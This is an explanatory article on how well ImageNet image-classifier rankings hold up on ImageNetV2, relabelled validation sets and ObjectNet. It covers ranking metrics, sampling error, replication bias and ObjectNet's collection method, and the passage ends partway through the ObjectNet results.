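# Robustness of ImageNet model rankings to dataset shift: ObjectNet, other recognition benchmarks and the limits of transfer

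## What it means for a model ranking to carry over

The robustness of ImageNet model rankings is the degree to which image classifiers keep the same ranking when tested on images from outside ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs in computer vision. An image classifier is a program that names what a picture shows. Since 2012, researchers have judged new classifiers largely by their accuracy on ImageNet. How useful that ranking is depends on whether it holds for pictures that look different, come from another source or serve another purpose.

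### ImageNet and its single number

ImageNet began in 2009 as a very large image database. Its builders took nouns from WordNet, a hierarchy of English concepts, searched the web for photographs of each one, and paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk to confirm which photographs fitted. By August 2014 it held about 14.2 million images of 21,841 concepts, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers' account of the yearly competition they ran on part of the database. The competition used 1,000 classes. Researchers now usually use "ImageNet" to mean the 2012 edition, which has 1,281,167 training, 50,000 validation and 100,000 test photographs, and whose classes include 120 breeds of dog. The organisers keep the test labels secret, so papers normally report accuracy on the validation photographs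 (*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset*, 2024).

Most classifiers for this task are neural networks. A network's architecture is the layout of its layers and connections, and its weights are the numbers that training adjusts. The network computes a score for each of the 1,000 classes from a photograph, and its first guess is the class with the highest score. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test photographs for which the first guess matches the label.

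The competition ranked teams by top-5 error, the share of photographs for which none of a program's five guesses matched the label. The organisers allowed five guesses because each photograph has only one label, even if it shows several things. For example, a picture labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple. Russakovsky and colleagues found that top-1 error, which counts only the first guess, put the entries in the same order.

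The number was so influential because every team trained on the same photographs and faced the same hidden test, so a difference in score pointed to a difference in method. In 2012 a University of Toronto team entered AlexNet, a deep convolutional network, which scans an image for local patterns in successive layers. Its top-5 error was 16.4%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. A year later the vast majority of entries were deep convolutional networks. By 2017 the winning error had fallen to 2.25%, and the classification contest ended that year with its goal essentially met, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

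By then ImageNet accuracy had become the field's measure of progress. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, point out that researchers adopted dropout and batch normalisation, two training techniques that spread throughout deep learning, because they improved ImageNet scores. But classifiers are meant to work on photographs beyond the 50,000 in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers had been using for years to choose between designs.

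### Accuracy, order and relative improvement

"ImageNet results carry over" can mean that a model's accuracy is about the same on other images, that the models keep their order, or that each model's improvement over earlier ones stays about as large. An invented example illustrates the difference. Model A scores 70% on ImageNet, model B scores 80%, and a researcher tests both on three other photograph collections, X, Y and Z.

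| Test images | Model A | Model B | B's lead in points | B's accuracy divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70% | 80% | 10 | 1.14 |
| Collection X | 49% | 56% | 7 | 1.14 |
| Collection Y | 49% | 50% | 1 | 1.02 |
| Collection Z | 49% | 45% | −4 | 0.92 |

On collection X, both models lose more than twenty points, so their ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to their accuracy there, but B still beats A by the same proportion. On Y, B still beats A, but its advantage almost disappears. On Z, A beats B, so choosing by ImageNet ranking would give the wrong model.

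If accuracies carry over exactly, so do the proportions, and if the proportions carry over, so does the order. The reverse is not true, so the claim about order is the weakest of the three and the easiest to support with evidence.

The claim about improvements also depends on how they are measured. The ratio of B's accuracy to A's is the same on X as on ImageNet, but B's lead shrinks from ten percentage points to seven. B makes a third fewer mistakes than A on ImageNet and only about 14% fewer on X. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, use the ratio, dividing each model's accuracy by AlexNet's on the same dataset. A study that measured gaps in percentage points could report from the same results that the gaps had narrowed.

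A model that loses less accuracy than another on new images can still rank below it. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) give a hypothetical example in which one model falls from 80% to 75% on new images and another falls from 90% to 76%. They call the first model more robust, although the second is still more accurate. To separate robustness from accuracy, they define effective robustness as a model's accuracy on the new images beyond what its standard accuracy predicts. Someone who only wants the most accurate classifier for the new images would still choose the second model.

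Whether a model's ranking or its error rate matters more depends on the use. A hospital that plans to act on a classifier's output needs to know how often it will be wrong, which a correct ranking doesn't show. A researcher choosing an architecture to develop further mostly needs the ranking. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that the evidence supports inferences about rankings much better than inferences about absolute error rates. Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote *ImageNot*, goes further in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, where he calls rankings "the primary scientific export" of benchmarks. His argument supports using ImageNet to guide research, but not to predict how often a classifier will be wrong in a hospital.

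### Re-testing, retraining and fine-tuning

"Model" can mean an architecture or a particular network with trained weights, and studies of whether rankings carry over differ in which of these they move to the new setting.

In re-testing, researchers score trained networks on new images without changing the weights. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) with a newly collected version of the validation set, and accuracies dropped by 11 to 14 points. The new images must show classes the networks were trained on. Re-testing shows whether the network that is better on ImageNet is also better on the new images, which matters to someone who downloads a trained classifier and uses it as it is.

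Comparing model rankings on ImageNet and another test set is a poor way to learn whether architecture is responsible for the order. The networks were usually all trained on the same 1.28 million photographs, and the second test set often has a good deal in common with ImageNet. Salaudeen and Hardt note that some earlier studies altered ImageNet's own photographs, while others collected new ones from the same website, Flickr, or labelled them by the same procedure. These studies also generally kept ImageNet's classes and the weights trained on ImageNet. Any of these shared features might be keeping the order stable.

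In a retraining study, researchers train each architecture from scratch on a different dataset and test it on held-out images from that dataset. The result helps show whether the field would have picked the same architectures if its standard benchmark had been different. This is a question of external validity, the degree to which a conclusion drawn in one setting holds in others. Accuracies on the two datasets are not directly comparable, because the classes differ and one task may be harder.

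Retraining also gives the experimenter more ways to introduce error. Training involves many settings, such as the size of each adjustment to the weights, and researchers spent years finding good ones for ImageNet. An experimenter who knows the expected order might unintentionally keep tuning these settings until each architecture ranks where expected. Salaudeen and Hardt guarded against this by fixing an equal tuning budget for every architecture in advance, though this may have left some of them undertrained.

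Fine-tuning starts from a model's ImageNet weights and continues training on labelled images from a new task, updating either all the weights or only those of the last layer. Salaudeen and Hardt tried both on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs and ships. Such experiments test whether a better ImageNet model makes a better starting point, which matters to a laboratory that has a few thousand labelled scans and cannot train a large network from scratch. Recht and colleagues point out that transfer experiments like those of Kornblith and colleagues cannot measure how much accuracy a model loses when the way people collect the data changes slightly, because the extra training adapts the network to the new images.

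The three designs can produce different rankings without any of them being wrong. An architecture might come first whenever researchers retrain it and still do badly in re-testing, because training on ImageNet photographs fitted its weights to patterns that don't hold elsewhere.

### Comparing two rankings

The usual summary of how well two rankings agree is Kendall's tau. Take every possible pair of models and check whether the two test sets put the pair in the same order. If *C* pairs agree, *D* pairs disagree and there are *n* models, then

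$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Kendall's tau (τ) compares two rankings by taking the number of model pairs they put in the same order, subtracting the number they put in opposite orders, and dividing by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1, exactly reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. Five models make ten pairs, so if a new test set swaps only the third and fourth models, nine pairs agree, one disagrees, and tau is 0.8. Without ties, the share of pairs that agree is (1 + τ)/2, so at a tau of 0.5 one pair in four is still in the opposite order.

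Tau counts every pair of models equally, so it can overstate how well a ranking carries over. A list that runs from AlexNet, with a top-1 accuracy of 56.5%, to networks above 80% contains many pairs whose order hardly any test would reverse. Tau over the whole list can then be high even if the order among the best few models, which people are choosing between, is close to random.

Some disagreement between rankings is only noise. A test set is a sample, and another sample from the same source would give a slightly different accuracy. For an accuracy *p* measured on *n* images, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

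$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 10,000 images, the 95% margin of error is largest at an accuracy of 50%, where it is about 1 percentage point. At 80% accuracy it is about 0.8 points, or about 0.35 with ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Recht and colleagues give the same bound of 1 point for their 10,000 new photographs, and 2 points at 99.99% confidence.

Two models that lie closer together than this margin are best treated as tied. In Recht and colleagues' results, PNASNet led the original ranking with 82.9% and NASNet was fourth with 82.5%, but their confidence intervals overlapped. On the new photographs both scored 72.2%, with NASNet ranked first and PNASNet third. This change in order is almost no evidence about the quality of either network. In the 2014 ImageNet competition, the teams in third and fourth place had top-5 errors of 8.06% and 8.11%, each well within the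 other's confidence interval. The winners from 2012 to 2014, however, were significantly ahead of the runners-up even at the 99.9% level.

The rule is slightly too cautious when both models are tested on the same images, because only images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the gap between them. If two similar models differ in this way on one image in ten, the margin of error on their gap is about 0.6 points for 10,000 images. Retraining adds more noise, because the same architecture trained from different random starting weights reaches different accuracies. When Salaudeen and Hardt repeated their CIFAR-10 training runs three times, the error bars of most of the best models overlapped.

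### How images differ from one source to another

Statisticians call the process that generates a dataset its distribution. A distribution shift is any systematic difference between a model's training data and its test data. In-distribution accuracy is measured on held-out data from the training source, and out-of-distribution accuracy is measured on data from another source.

Taori and colleagues divide dataset shifts into natural and synthetic ones. A natural shift uses unmodified photographs from outside the original dataset, as with Recht and colleagues' new validation set or ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes. A synthetic shift alters existing images, for instance with noise, blur, simulated fog or heavy compression. Synthetic shifts are easy to define exactly and to apply to any picture. Natural ones are closer to the images a classifier receives in use, but it is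 often hard to say what has changed.

When researchers plot each model's accuracy on ImageNet against its accuracy on a shifted test set, the points often fall close to a straight line. The line tends to be straighter on the probit scale, which replaces each accuracy with the value of the inverse normal cumulative distribution function, Φ⁻¹. For their new test set Recht and colleagues write the relation as

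$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) = u \cdot \Phi^{-1}(\text{original accuracy}) + v$$

where *u* and *v* are constants fitted to the whole set of models. The scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%. Going from 50% to 60% is a step of 0.25 on it, and going from 89% to 99% is a step of 1.1, which matches the intuition that the last few errors are the hardest to remove. Because Φ⁻¹ always rises with accuracy, the change of scale never alters a ranking. If every model sat exactly on a rising line, the two rankings would be identical, so any change of order comes from models that lie off the line.

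Spurious correlations are one reason a model might lie off the trend line. A spurious correlation is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. If most photographs of cows show grass, a network can score well by detecting grass, but it will then fail on a cow on a beach. Salaudeen and Hardt cite earlier work showing that ImageNet models tend to rely on backgrounds. If all models rely on the background equally, they should all lose accuracy together, and their ranking may stay the same. But if one model leads because it relies more on the background, it will lose that lead when the background changes.

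The evidence so far suggests that an ImageNet ranking can carry over to other images but does not always do so. Salaudeen and Hardt retrained nine architectures on a dataset deliberately unlike ImageNet and got exactly the same order, while *BioBench* (2025) compared 46 pre-trained models on biology images and found a rank correlation with ImageNet of only 0.55. The question is when a lead on ImageNet, large enough not to be a tie, is good reason to expect a lead on other images. The answer may depend on the kind of shift and on what researchers reuse: the trained weights, the architecture or a starting point for further training.

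## ImageNetV2 and relabelled ImageNet: repeating the original measurement

The mildest test of an ImageNet ranking is to repeat the measurement. Researchers have done this both by collecting new photographs with the same method and by correcting the labels of the old ones. If the order of models depended on which 50,000 photographs are in the validation set, or on mistakes in their labels, it should change under these tests.

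### Building ImageNetV2

Recht and colleagues built ImageNetV2, a second validation set of 10,000 photographs, by following the original ImageNet collection process as closely as they could. They chose to replicate the original validation set because nearly all its photographs came from a single source, Flickr, and because most papers report accuracy on it.

To build ImageNetV2, Recht et al. first searched Flickr for each of the 1,000 classes, using the class's WordNet synonyms as search terms. They used photographs from the year after July 2012, when the organisers released the competition data, and extended this to two years for classes that ran short. Searching the original period would have risked finding only images left over from ImageNet's collection. They sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's "relevance" order might rely on a classifier trained on ImageNet. The search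 produced 208,145 candidates.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then looked at the candidates in grids of 48, with a definition of the class, and ticked every photograph that contained the object. At least ten workers saw each grid, and the share of them who ticked an image is its selection frequency. A clear picture of an African elephant usually scores between 0.8 and 1. Pictures for the class "nail" (the metal fastener) score much lower because many workers expect fingernails. Each grid also contained at least six original validation photographs, so the same workers judged old and new images together.

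The team used these judgements to match the new set to the old one. For each class, they sorted the original photographs into five bands of selection frequency and drew ten new photographs with the same mix of bands. The average selection frequency was 0.73 for the new set and 0.71 for the original photographs. They then looked at every new image and replaced wrong or near-duplicate ones, repeating this for 33 rounds until nothing changed. In one round, about half of the new "great white shark" pictures turned out to show museum models or statues, which were rarer in the original set. This checking raised accuracy on the new set by about 4 points, so it didn't cause the drop in accuracy that followed.

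### Lower scores in nearly the same order

Recht and colleagues ran 67 classifiers on both sets, from methods that predate deep networks to the best networks of 2018. A straight line summarises the drop of 11 to 14 points well:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2$$

with both accuracies in percent. The line predicts that a network with 80% on ImageNet will score about 69% on ImageNetV2, and one with 70% about 58%. The gap between them grows from 10 points to 11.

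Whether the improvements also grew depends on the measure. PNASNet's accuracy is 1.47 times AlexNet's on ImageNet and 1.64 times on ImageNetV2. But PNASNet makes 61% fewer mistakes than AlexNet on ImageNet and only 50% fewer on ImageNetV2.

The models' order barely changed. Recht and colleagues show eight of their models in a summary table, few enough to work out Kendall's tau by hand.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Place on ImageNet | Place on ImageNetV2 |
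|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 2 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 2 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 3 | 3 |
| Inception-v3 | 78.0% | 66.1% | 4 | 4 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 5 | 5 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 6 | 6 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 7 | 7 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 8 | 8 |

Eight models make 28 pairs. Only PNASNet and NASNet swap places, so 27 pairs agree and one disagrees:

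$$\tau = \frac{27 - 1}{28} \approx 0.93$$

This apparently strong agreement comes mostly from pairs such as ResNet-152 and AlexNet, which are more than 20 points apart. The only pair that changes order is the top two, whose scores are too close to rank.

The full list of 67 models shows the same pattern, with only 39 of 2,211 pairs changing order, a tau of about 0.96. Among the top twenty, 14 of 190 pairs change, and tau falls to 0.85. Among the top four, five of the six pairs change. Those four, two versions each of PNASNet and NASNet, lie within half a point of one another on ImageNet and are best treated as tied. The two lists are identical from fifth to ninth place. The network that rose furthest, an early Inception network with batch normalisation, moved from 48th to 43rd, in a part of the list where several networks lie within a point of each other. Later studies with hundreds of models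 include ImageNetV2 among their test sets.

### Why the new photographs were harder

To find out what caused the drop, Recht and colleagues split it into three parts. Let *S* be the original test photographs, *D* the source they came from, and *S′* and *D′* the new photographs and their source. If *A* is a model's accuracy, then

$$A_S - A_{S'} = (A_S - A_D) + (A_D - A_{D'}) + (A_{D'} - A_{S'})$$

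The drop in accuracy from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 can be split into three parts. The adaptivity gap is the advantage a model gains because researchers tuned it on the original photographs. The distribution gap arises if the new photographs come from a harder source than the old ones. The third part is sampling error, which is only about 1 percentage point either way with 10,000 images, so tuning and harder photographs are the main possible causes of the drop.

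The argument that ImageNetV2's photographs are harder starts with two more test sets that Recht and colleagues drew from the same Flickr candidates. One contains only images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and the other contains the ten images in each class that workers selected most often.

| Test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original (ImageNetV2) | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
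| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Ten most-selected images per class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain Flickr photographs with checked labels, yet average accuracy is about 14 points lower on the hardest set than on the easiest. That is about the gap on ImageNet between the best and worst networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and two small networks of similar accuracy. A score such as "72% on new Flickr photographs" therefore means little without knowing how the photographs were chosen. The ranking of the networks depends much less on this choice, because in all three sets the new accuracies lie close to a straight line when plotted against the original ones.

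The table also shows that models do worse on the middle set than on the original validation photographs, even though the middle set has a higher average selection frequency (0.85 against 0.71). If selection frequency measures how easy an image is to recognise, models should do better on the middle set.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a likely explanation in how the images were matched. Ten workers can only roughly estimate an image's selection frequency, the share of a very large crowd who would select it. These estimates are right on average, but choosing images by them introduces bias. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching fair coins with rigged coins that always land heads. Fair coins chosen because they landed heads ten times in a row look just like the rigged ones, but on the next ten flips they will land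 heads only about half the time.

Most Flickr search results are poor pictures of the class, so a candidate that eight out of ten workers selected is often a mediocre image that scored well by chance. An original ImageNet photograph with the same selection rate is more often a good image, because the original photographs had already been filtered years earlier. Matching the selection rates therefore produces a new set whose images are harder to recognise than the old ones.

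A simplified model gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose the true selection frequencies *s* of the candidates follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, and those of the original photographs follow one with α + 1 and β. If *n* workers judge each image, the matched set has the distribution

$$p_{\text{new}}(s) = \frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{original}}(s) + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{Flickr}}(s)$$

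With α = β = 2 and ten workers, 71% of the new set has the right mix of images and 29% is like the unfiltered search results. With forty workers, the second share falls to 9%.

Engstrom and colleagues then had forty workers judge each image. They mixed old and new photographs in the same grids and accepted only workers with a good record. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original photographs and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, so people did find the new images harder to recognise. In Recht and colleagues' own data, matching with five workers per image instead of ten widened the accuracy gap from 12 to 14 points, as the explanation predicts.

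Engstrom and colleagues estimated how large the drop would be with a proper match by estimating each model's accuracy on ImageNetV2 reweighted to match the original ImageNet's mix of selection frequencies. Using the new readings directly reduced the average drop from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Because readings from forty workers are still somewhat noisy, they also fitted a statistical model of the true frequencies, which reduced the drop to 3.6 ± 1.5 points. The other 8.1 points come from the bias in matching.

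The remaining 3.6 points could have several causes. The correction doesn't account for differences in how readily workers select images. The original photographs were also approved by two groups of workers, in about 2010 and again in the replication, while the new ones needed approval only from the second group. Overfitting could account for some of the rest.

The correction shows that most of the drop in accuracy reflects a difference between the original and new images that the replication was meant to remove. It doesn't make the classifiers better on harder photographs. The corrected accuracies still follow a straight line, so the main finding about model rankings holds.

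### Overfitting by reusing the test set

Researchers repeatedly chose designs by their accuracy on the same 50,000 validation photographs, so some designs might have worked only on those photographs. If so, progress on ImageNet would be partly an illusion, and ImageNet rankings would favour the designs that people had tuned the most.

The slope of the line tests for overfitting. Later networks followed more rounds of tuning, so any overfitting should have inflated their scores more than earlier networks' scores. Their advantage should then shrink on new photographs, giving a slope below 1 or a line that flattens at the top. Recht and colleagues found a slope of 1.11 (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 1.19) and no flattening.

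Engstrom and colleagues' correction weakens this argument. After it, the slope is 1.01 ± 0.09, so a one-point gain on ImageNet still corresponds to a gain of about one point on the new photographs, but the data no longer show a larger gain there. The slope also depends on the scale. On the probit scale, accuracy rises from AlexNet to PNASNet by 0.79 on ImageNet and 0.74 on ImageNetV2, a slope slightly below 1. The safest conclusion is that later models kept most or all of their gains on the new photographs, which is hard to reconcile with years of severe overfitting.

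Recht and colleagues also tested more directly whether overuse had made the validation photographs unusually easy. They held out five groups of 50,000 training photographs in turn, trained the popular network ResNet-50 on the rest together with the validation photographs, and tested it on the held-out group. If overuse had had this effect, the network should have scored lower on the held-out groups than on the validation set. Its top-5 accuracy was about 92.6% on each group, almost the same as on the validation set, against 84.7% on ImageNetV2. This result is only partly reassuring, because researchers may also have tuned designs to do well on the training photographs.

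A slope of 1 or more can't rule out overfitting that inflates every model's ImageNet score by the same amount, because that would move the whole line down without changing its slope. Such overfitting wouldn't change which model is better. Detecting it would take photographs from the original collection that had been kept hidden, and Recht and colleagues recommend that builders of future datasets set some aside.

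It is less clear why there was so little overfitting. Recht and colleagues suggest that the networks researchers could realistically train were too similar for tuning to find one that suited only the validation photographs. They also suggest that the research community may unintentionally follow something like the Ladder, an algorithm that protects competitions by limiting what contestants can learn from the test set. Their data don't favour either explanation.

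### People on the same photographs

The accuracy drop would be less worrying if the new photographs were harder for people too. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) tested this on five of its authors. First, three of them reviewed every prediction that 72 published networks had made on about 40,000 photographs from ImageNet and Recht and colleagues' new sets, and marked each as correct or not. This gave many photographs more than one correct label, so "desk" and "keyboard" could both be right for the same picture. The five then practised on other validation photographs, with a 400-page guide to telling similar classes apart, and labelled 1,000 photographs from each test set.

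| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 8.4 |
| FixRes (best network) | 95.5% | 89.6% | 5.9 |
| Human A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 0.8 |
| Human B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 0.8 |
| Human C | 96.2% | 96.7% | −0.5 |
| Human D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 0.9 |
| Human E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 0.7 |

On ImageNetV2, all five people scored within a point of their ImageNet accuracy, while every network lost 5 to 8 points. With 1,000 photographs per set, the study could easily have missed a human drop of about a point, but not one of five points. The three people who had reviewed the photographs waited six months before the test to make it less likely that they would remember answers. The other two, D and E, had never seen the photographs and showed the same pattern.

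Accepting several labels per image reduced the networks' accuracy drop in percentage points, but it didn't make them more robust. ResNet-50's error rate is about 50% higher on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, whether it is scored on one label or several. The drop is smaller mostly because accepting several labels lowers the error rate the networks start from on ImageNet.

This is compatible with Engstrom and colleagues' finding that people tick ImageNetV2 images less often, because the two groups had different tasks. Crowd workers glance at a grid of pictures and decide whether each one fits a class they may hardly know, while Shankar and colleagues' labellers had trained for weeks and could look classes up. A hurried worker can reject a photograph that a careful expert finds clear. The new images seem to be harder than the originals for networks and casual viewers, but about as easy for trained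 people.

Including people also changes the ranking. FixRes, a network first trained on a billion Instagram photographs, beat Humans A and B on ImageNet. On ImageNetV2 it scored below all five people, although its gap to Human A was within the margin of error. The order is stable among networks, which all lose accuracy in a similar way, but it may not hold for a classifier that works differently.

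### New labels for the old photographs

ImageNetV2 can't reveal labelling problems that it shares with the original ImageNet. In both sets, each photograph has a single label, which workers confirmed without comparing it with the other 999 possible labels. A picture labelled "passenger car" may show a school bus. ImageNet also has near-identical classes such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". If models gain accuracy by learning which of several reasonable labels ImageNet tends to use, their accuracy will rise on ImageNetV2 too.

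Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabelled the ImageNet validation set. They took label suggestions from six models, kept the original label wherever all six agreed with it, and sent the remaining 24,889 photographs to five human raters each. Each rater saw up to eight suggested labels for a photograph and said whether each one applied. The new labels, called ReaL ("reassessed labels"), allow several correct answers per photograph and exclude 3,163 photographs that had no accepted label. A model's ReaL accuracy is the share of the other photographs whose accepted labels include its top prediction.

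Among the weaker half of the models, each extra point of ImageNet accuracy went with 0.86 points of ReaL accuracy, but among the stronger half it went with only 0.51. Beyer and colleagues found that one reason was photographs with several correct labels. Pictures of desktop computers, for example, usually also show a monitor and a keyboard, so a model that picked one of the correct labels at random would match ImageNet's label "desktop computer" about 30% of the time. The strongest network matched it 71% of the time because it had learned which label ImageNet tends to use, and this has little to do with recognising objects.

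The models still rank in almost the same order under the new labels. Beyer and colleagues list 29 individual models, and only two of the 406 pairs change order. Noisy Student, the best model on the old labels, remains first, but its lead over second-placed BiT-L shrinks from 0.83 points to 0.01, which is effectively a tie.

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) describe a larger relabelling, called ReImageNet, in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They trained seven annotators to draw a box around every object that a viewer would notice straight away. They found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, 33.3% of the photographs deserve more than one label, and 3.8% contain nothing from the 1,000 classes. The same group's earlier study of 625 of the classes, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), found that about 40% of the photographs had several valid labels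 and 5% had none.

Volkov and colleagues compared ten models of three kinds: networks trained on ImageNet's labels, models trained on images paired with text, and general-purpose models that can answer questions about images.

| Model | Kind | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | ImageNet labels | 91.3% | 91.4% |
| EffNet-L2 | ImageNet labels | 89.8% | 90.5% |
| EffNetV2 | ImageNet labels | 87.1% | 88.2% |
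| SigLIP2-g | Images and text | 86.7% | 89.0% |
| DINOv3 | ImageNet labels | 86.5% | 87.7% |
| SigLIP2 | Images and text | 85.8% | 88.4% |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 84.9% | 87.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | General-purpose | 72.5% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | General-purpose | 71.0% | 77.0% |
| Gemma 4 | General-purpose | 69.5% | 74.9% |

The top two and the bottom three keep their places. The five in the middle, which are within about two points of each other on the original labels, change order. EffNetV2 drops from third to fifth and DINOv3 from fifth to seventh, while all three SigLIP models move up. Four of the 45 model pairs swap order, which gives a tau of about 0.82.

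These changes are more than noise, because they vary with how the models were trained. The networks trained on ImageNet's labels gain at most 1.2 points from the correction, the image-and-text models 2 to 3, and the general-purpose models 5 to 6. The original labels therefore favour models that learned from labels of the same kind. The effect is strongest on the 2,763 photographs that show a single class and carry the wrong original label. On these, GPT-5.4 is right 46% of the time, while EVA-02, the overall leader, is right 36% of the time, the lowest of the ten. A ranking on the original labels is most reliable when it compares models trained in the same way.

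The new labels may also be biased. The annotators could see suggestions from OpenCLIP, and Volkov and colleagues accept that these may have influenced some decisions. Because OpenCLIP and SigLIP both learned from images paired with text, this could explain part of the SigLIP models' rise.

ImageNetV2 also has labelling mistakes, despite a manual review of every image. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of its 10,000 photographs are mislabelled, based on how often two dissimilar models agree with each other but not with the label. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) tested 66 networks trained on ImageNet's labels and found 726 ImageNetV2 photographs that all of them got wrong. An independent human relabelling found that 67% of these had wrong labels.

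Guo also measured how corrected labels change the ranking on ImageNet-Hard, a set of images chosen because a strong model failed on them. For the images taken from ImageNet itself, Kendall's tau between the old and corrected rankings of 103 models is 0.93, and models in the top ten move by at most two places. Accepting the new labels alongside the old ones raises the best model's accuracy by 8 points, while accepting only the new labels raises it by 1 point.

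Guo found that ReaL and ReImageNet disagree about whether the original label is right for 14% of the validation photographs, so the order of two models less than a percentage point apart in accuracy can depend on which set of corrected labels a researcher uses.

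## ObjectNet: household objects in random poses, rooms and viewpoints

ImageNet's validation photographs and ImageNetV2 both come almost entirely from Flickr, where people post pictures they want others to see. These pictures tend to show a chair upright, from the front, in a room where chairs are usually found. A network that has learned these patterns along with what a chair looks like will do well on both test sets. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built ObjectNet, a test set of 50,000 photographs, to remove these patterns. They paid people to photograph household objects in their own homes, and assigned the room, the object's rotation and the camera's viewpoint at random.

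Random assignment could change the models' ranking as well as their scores. If frying pans appear in bedrooms as often as in kitchens, the room gives no clue to the label, so a network that leads on ImageNet because it uses backgrounds should lose that lead. ImageNetV2 could hardly reveal this reliance, because its backgrounds are like ImageNet's.

### How workers took the photographs

Barbu and colleagues started from a list of 420 common household objects. They removed 55, such as beds (hard to move), fire alarms (unsafe to handle) and armbands (people disagreed about what they are), and another 52 that were too rare. That left 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet.

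A worker on Mechanical Turk picked an object they had at home from a list of ten. The lists favoured classes that were short of photographs, which kept class sizes fairly equal. The worker's phone then showed a description of the object in one to four words, with no example picture, because one would have steered workers towards objects that looked like it. The phone next played an animation of a box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, turning into the requested position. The worker carried the object to the assigned room, lined it up with the box on the camera screen and took the picture.

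| Setting | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Room | Kitchen, living room, bedroom, washroom |
| Viewpoint | From above, at 45 degrees, from the side |
| Rotation of the object | 50 positions spread over a sphere |

These settings make 600 combinations, and each class has about 160 photographs on average. The dataset can therefore show the average effect of a setting, but not how a network handles a particular combination, such as an upside-down teapot photographed from above in a bedroom.

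Barbu and colleagues collected 95,824 photographs from 5,982 workers and kept 50,000. About 23% of the submissions were pictures of a screen showing the object, which the team removed because models recognise them easily. Another 20% came from workplaces where many people do Mechanical Turk tasks, and would have repeated the same backgrounds. About 10% showed the wrong room or something private.

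ObjectNet's reviewers rejected a photograph only if it clearly broke the instructions, to avoid favouring pictures that are easy for people. ImageNet's builders did roughly the opposite by keeping the photographs that workers agreed on. The two datasets therefore differ in filtering as well as in pose and background.

ObjectNet has no training set. Its licence, as reproduced on Hugging Face, allows research and commercial use but forbids tuning a model's parameters on the images. Every photograph has a red border one pixel wide, which testers remove before running a model. The border should make the images traceable if they leak into a training collection. Barbu and colleagues had in mind a popular dataset of bird photographs that turned out to overlap with ImageNet, which cast doubt on some published results.

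### Lower scores for six networks, in the same direction

Barbu and colleagues tested six top-performing ImageNet networks from 2012 to 2018: AlexNet, VGG-19, ResNet-152, Inception-v4, NASNet-A and PNASNet-5L. They used only the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, and compared each network's accuracy on ObjectNet with its accuracy on ImageNet photographs of the same classes, which are slightly harder than the average ImageNet class. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet, whether they counted only the first guess or any of the top five. ResNet-152's first guess was correct for 29% of the ObjectNet objects.

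The drop is more than three times as large as the one on ImageNetV2, but networks that scored higher on ImageNet still scored higher on ObjectNet. The shared classes contain 18,574 photographs, so the margin of error on each score is only about 0.7 points, and sampling noise explains little of either result.

Six networks are weak evidence about rankings, though. They make only 15 pairs, most of them far apart in accuracy. Only NASNet-A and PNASNet-5L are as close as the models people use rankings to choose between. Taori and colleagues later fitted the trend on ObjectNet across 204 models.

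Barbu and colleagues also found no sign that the accuracy gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet was closing as networks improved. If every network loses the same number of percentage points, their ranking stays the same, but their relative accuracy and error rates change. For example, if two networks fall from 60% and 80% on ImageNet to 18% and 38% on new photographs, the better one becomes 2.1 times as accurate as the other instead of 1.3 times, but makes only 24% fewer mistakes instead of 50% fewer.

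### The effect of room, rotation and viewpoint

To find out where ResNet-152 failed, Barbu and colleagues broke down its accuracy by room, rotation and viewpoint. For each class, they ranked the rooms from highest to lowest accuracy, then averaged over classes. They did the same for rotations and viewpoints.

| Setting | Difference between best and worst |
|---|---|
| Room | 15 points |
| Rotation | 20 points |
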